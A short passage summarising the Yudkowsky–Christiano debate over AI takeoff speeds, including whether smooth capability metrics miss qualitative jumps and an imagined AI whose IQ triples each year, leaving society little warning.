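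Yudkowsky would object that smooth measures can miss the changes that matter. He asked Christiano whether any metric captured the felt difference between GPT-2 and GPT-3. Christiano wanted to discuss a particular application, and added that GPT-3 had cost about 100 times as much. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates the worry with an imaginary AI whose IQ triples every year. A minor journal publishes a paper about it in the year its IQ goes from 5 to 15, and it transforms society in the year its IQ goes from 66 to 200. Such a smooth curve would give people much less warning than they might expect.
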